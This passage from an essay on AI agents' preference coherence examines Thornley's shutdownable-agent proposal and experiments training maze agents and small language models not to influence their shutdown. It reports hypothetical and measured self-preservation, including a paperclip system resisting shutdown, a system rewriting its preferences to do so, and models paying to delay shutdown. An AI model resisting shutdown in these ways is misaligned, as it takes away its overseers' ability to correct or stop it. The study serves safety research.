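Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies may also reverse their policies when the government changes. Either the resulting losses are small or voting has benefits that outweigh them. These examples show that competition doesn't always eliminate exploitable ways of choosing, but they don't show that an AI system's losses would be equally small.

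Robert's case is harder to dismiss, because his choices lose lives even though no one is exploiting him. An AI system that allocates money, computing time or electricity makes many such choices every day. The pressure to be consistent probably comes mostly from these ordinary choices, and it is strongest where someone can measure the waste.

### Would training remove the weakness?

Making an agent more consistent takes effort that developers could instead put into improving its reasoning about finance, which might save it more money. Checking a large number of detailed options against one another also takes computation. So developers may reasonably leave some inconsistencies alone, particularly in situations that the system will rarely encounter.

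An agent might not want to repair its preferences either. Suppose an AI has the preferences of the dean's candidate and is designing its successor. It could break the circle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor might then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse. Breaking the circle is worthwhile only if the original expects to lose more by keeping it.

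Forcing a system to be consistent can make it less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tests a correction to language models' probabilities that prevents a bookmaker from making a guaranteed profit. When the correction reconciled the probabilities of statements and their negations, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. When it made two paraphrases of the same statement equally probable, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, because it could pull the better estimate towards the worse one. This experiment concerns beliefs rather than preferences, but repairing inconsistent preferences could go wrong in a similar way if the repair kept the wrong preference.

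Despite these objections, training will probably make systems more consistent in the situations they encounter most often, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. It gives us less reason to expect consistency in every possible situation, which the axioms require.

### Why would the result be one utility function?

Robert can avoid waste by using one rate for children and old people throughout the year, even if several rates would have been acceptable in January. He doesn't need to have had a complete ranking all along.

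A defender of the forecast can reply that complete preferences are simpler to build. An agent with a single utility function compares two numbers and needs no rule for handling gaps in its preferences. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some actions more than others, usually gives every outcome a numerical reward. Developers who use it tend to get a ranking of all outcomes, whether or not gaps would be harmful.

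This is a good reason to expect complete preferences by default, but it is about engineering and no longer relies on the claim that gaps in preferences lead to loss. Developers who wanted gaps could change the rewards.

Even if the forecast were right, we would still need to know what kinds of goals training tends to produce, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

### A shutdown design that needs gaps

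In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) develops his proposal to give AI systems preferential gaps so that people can shut them down. He calls everything that happens until shutdown a "trajectory". The system should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose a badly designed system cares only about making paperclips. It can allow people to shut it down, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

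| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

A system that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's system only compares outcomes in which shutdown happens at the same time, whether early or late. In both cases, it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting, so it lets people shut it down.

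The argument also needs the principle that an agent won't pay to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. Thornley gives the example of a wheel that decides which flavour of ice cream you get. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. He expects training to teach agents this principle anyway, because a robot that bribed a barista to hand it one of two identical coffees would be wasting its user's money.

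Thornley argues that a competent system gives every possible length of time before shutdown some chance of happening, whether it allows or resists shutdown. It can therefore compare the two options length by length, as in the table, so it need not resist at random even if it has no preference about when it shuts down.

The design would fail if a capable system had to close the gaps in its preferences to avoid losing money. Thornley appeals to resolute choice to answer the money pumps that exploit such gaps. He also proves, with some extra conditions, that the system will have complete preferences over the options it meets in use, provided those options all give some chance to the same lengths, so a dealer would find no gaps to exploit. The system compares these options by adding up the utility it expects for each length, ignoring how likely each length is.

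However, these preferences violate independence. Thornley gives an example with three lotteries, told here in paperclips:

| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 paperclip (80% chance) | 6 paperclips (20% chance) |
| Y | 1 paperclip (20% chance) | 5 paperclips (80% chance) |
| Z | cannot happen | 1 paperclip (100% chance) |

The system prefers X to Y, because X is as good if shutdown is early and better if it is late. With a coin toss that gives it X on heads and Z on tails, the system expects about 1.8 paperclips if shutdown is late. With Y on heads instead, it expects about 2.8, because the good result makes up more of the cases in which shutdown is late. Early shutdown yields one paperclip either way, so the system prefers the toss with Y.

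Gustafsson's independence pump exploits this kind of reversal, and it doesn't assume completeness. Suppose the system holds the ticket with Y, and a trader plans to offer X for Y if the coin lands heads. The system knows it would accept and end up with the ticket it likes less, so it pays the trader a small fee not to make the offer.

Thornley recognises that the threat of such pumps might lead the system to change its preferences so that it favoured Y over X and resisted shutdown to get Y. He expects this change to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks people would probably notice it, since the easiest way to make it is unlikely to be secret. He adds that a system able to change its preferences could hardly do better than to shut itself down at once unless it received very good news. These answers may be right, but they depend on what future systems can do and how well people monitor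 them.

The design can also waste its users' money. In another of Thornley's examples, a system can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The system steals because doing so makes it $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. As a result, its user can expect about $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the system down and retrain it not to steal. But an owner who cared only about profit would have reason to choose a different design.

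### Training systems to have gaps

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for training these preferences. The system repeats the same task many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. It earns the most reward by varying the length at random while performing as well as possible within each length.

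Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) tried this on neural networks that collect coins in a small maze, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured how evenly the agents chose between episode lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. Agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0.00, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm.

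In unfamiliar mazes, the new agents collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents' scores support the view that complete preferences are the default, but the new agents' suggest that gaps in preferences need not make a system worse at its task. However, this measure excludes coins that an agent misses by choosing a shorter run, which a user might also care about.

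Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices. In one of these choices, a model has to write a policy memo, and a short run can earn a score of 7 or 6, while a longer run can earn 10 or 8. On 500 new choices of this kind, training reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing a longer run from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models still almost always chose the better result for a given length.

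This even split could reflect either a gap or indifference. A model with a gap could split evenly between the short run that scores 7 and either long run, even though it prefers the long run that scores 10 to the one that scores 8.

A harder test asked whether the models would pay to delay shutdown, which they had not practised. In one example, a model has a 60% chance of an early shutdown and a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late shutdown and a score of 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but both scores then fall by one point. Paying raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would pay. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results for 500 such choices:

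| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Choices where paying was the likelier answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to a new kind of choice. But Thornley's theory requires a system never to give anything up to influence shutdown, and Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it picked answers according to these probabilities. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length, so it had partly learned to avoid that option whatever its effects. The sacrifices were also hypothetical, since the researchers read off the probability of each answer and no model gave anything up to stay on.

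### Do language models choose consistently?

Most research on language models' preferences also relies on hypothetical choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave models choices between described outcomes and tested whether one utility function could account for their answers. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. This trend matches the forecast, but the models lost nothing by being inconsistent, so we can't conclude that avoiding losses caused it.

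The study is also weak evidence for completeness. If a model's answer depends on which option comes first, Mazeika and colleagues treat the model as indifferent between the two. But a model with a preferential gap between the options might also choose by order, and might do so even after one option is slightly improved.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds cycles in the stated choices of several models, across several subjects, that no single ranking can explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicts further choices better than one ranking does. The models may therefore be like a person whose preferences change with their mood.

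The wording of questions also affects how coherently models choose. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models' choices among gambles against two standards. Under the first, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C must usually choose A over C. Under the second, some mixture of consistent rankings must be able to produce the model's choices. Clear failures were few, and most occurred when the questions gave the chances of winning as percentages. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct failed both standards.

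All the failures came from models that developers had trained further to chat or follow instructions. The base models, without this training, passed. So further training doesn't always make a model's choices more consistent. But a model that picked at random would also pass both standards, so passing doesn't show that the base models had stable preferences. This study, too, tested stated choices rather than losses.

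A model may state consistent preferences without acting on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, inferred models' utilities from their stated choices, then offered them outcomes they rated highly in return for good work. The tasks included essays, grant abstracts and translations, judged by a panel of language models that were not told which incentive the writer had received. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere. A system that doesn't act on its stated preferences won't waste resources pursuing them, however inconsistent they are.

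*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring loss, although it concerns beliefs. It collected share-price forecasts from 15 models and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee from their inconsistencies. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions for each of 100 stock-date pairs. The guaranteed profit averaged about 21 cents per $100 staked. It was at least 10 cents per $100 in 48 of the 100 cases, but at least a dollar in only six. Rounding could account for no more than half a cent.

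These profits are calculated from the model's answers, so the model lost nothing. To test the forecast directly, an experimenter could give a model money that it needed for a task and let a trader make it repeated offers. If the model lost money, the experimenter could train it on its results in the task and then offer it different goods. A model that had only learned to refuse the first trader's offers might lose money again, while one whose preferences had become consistent would not.
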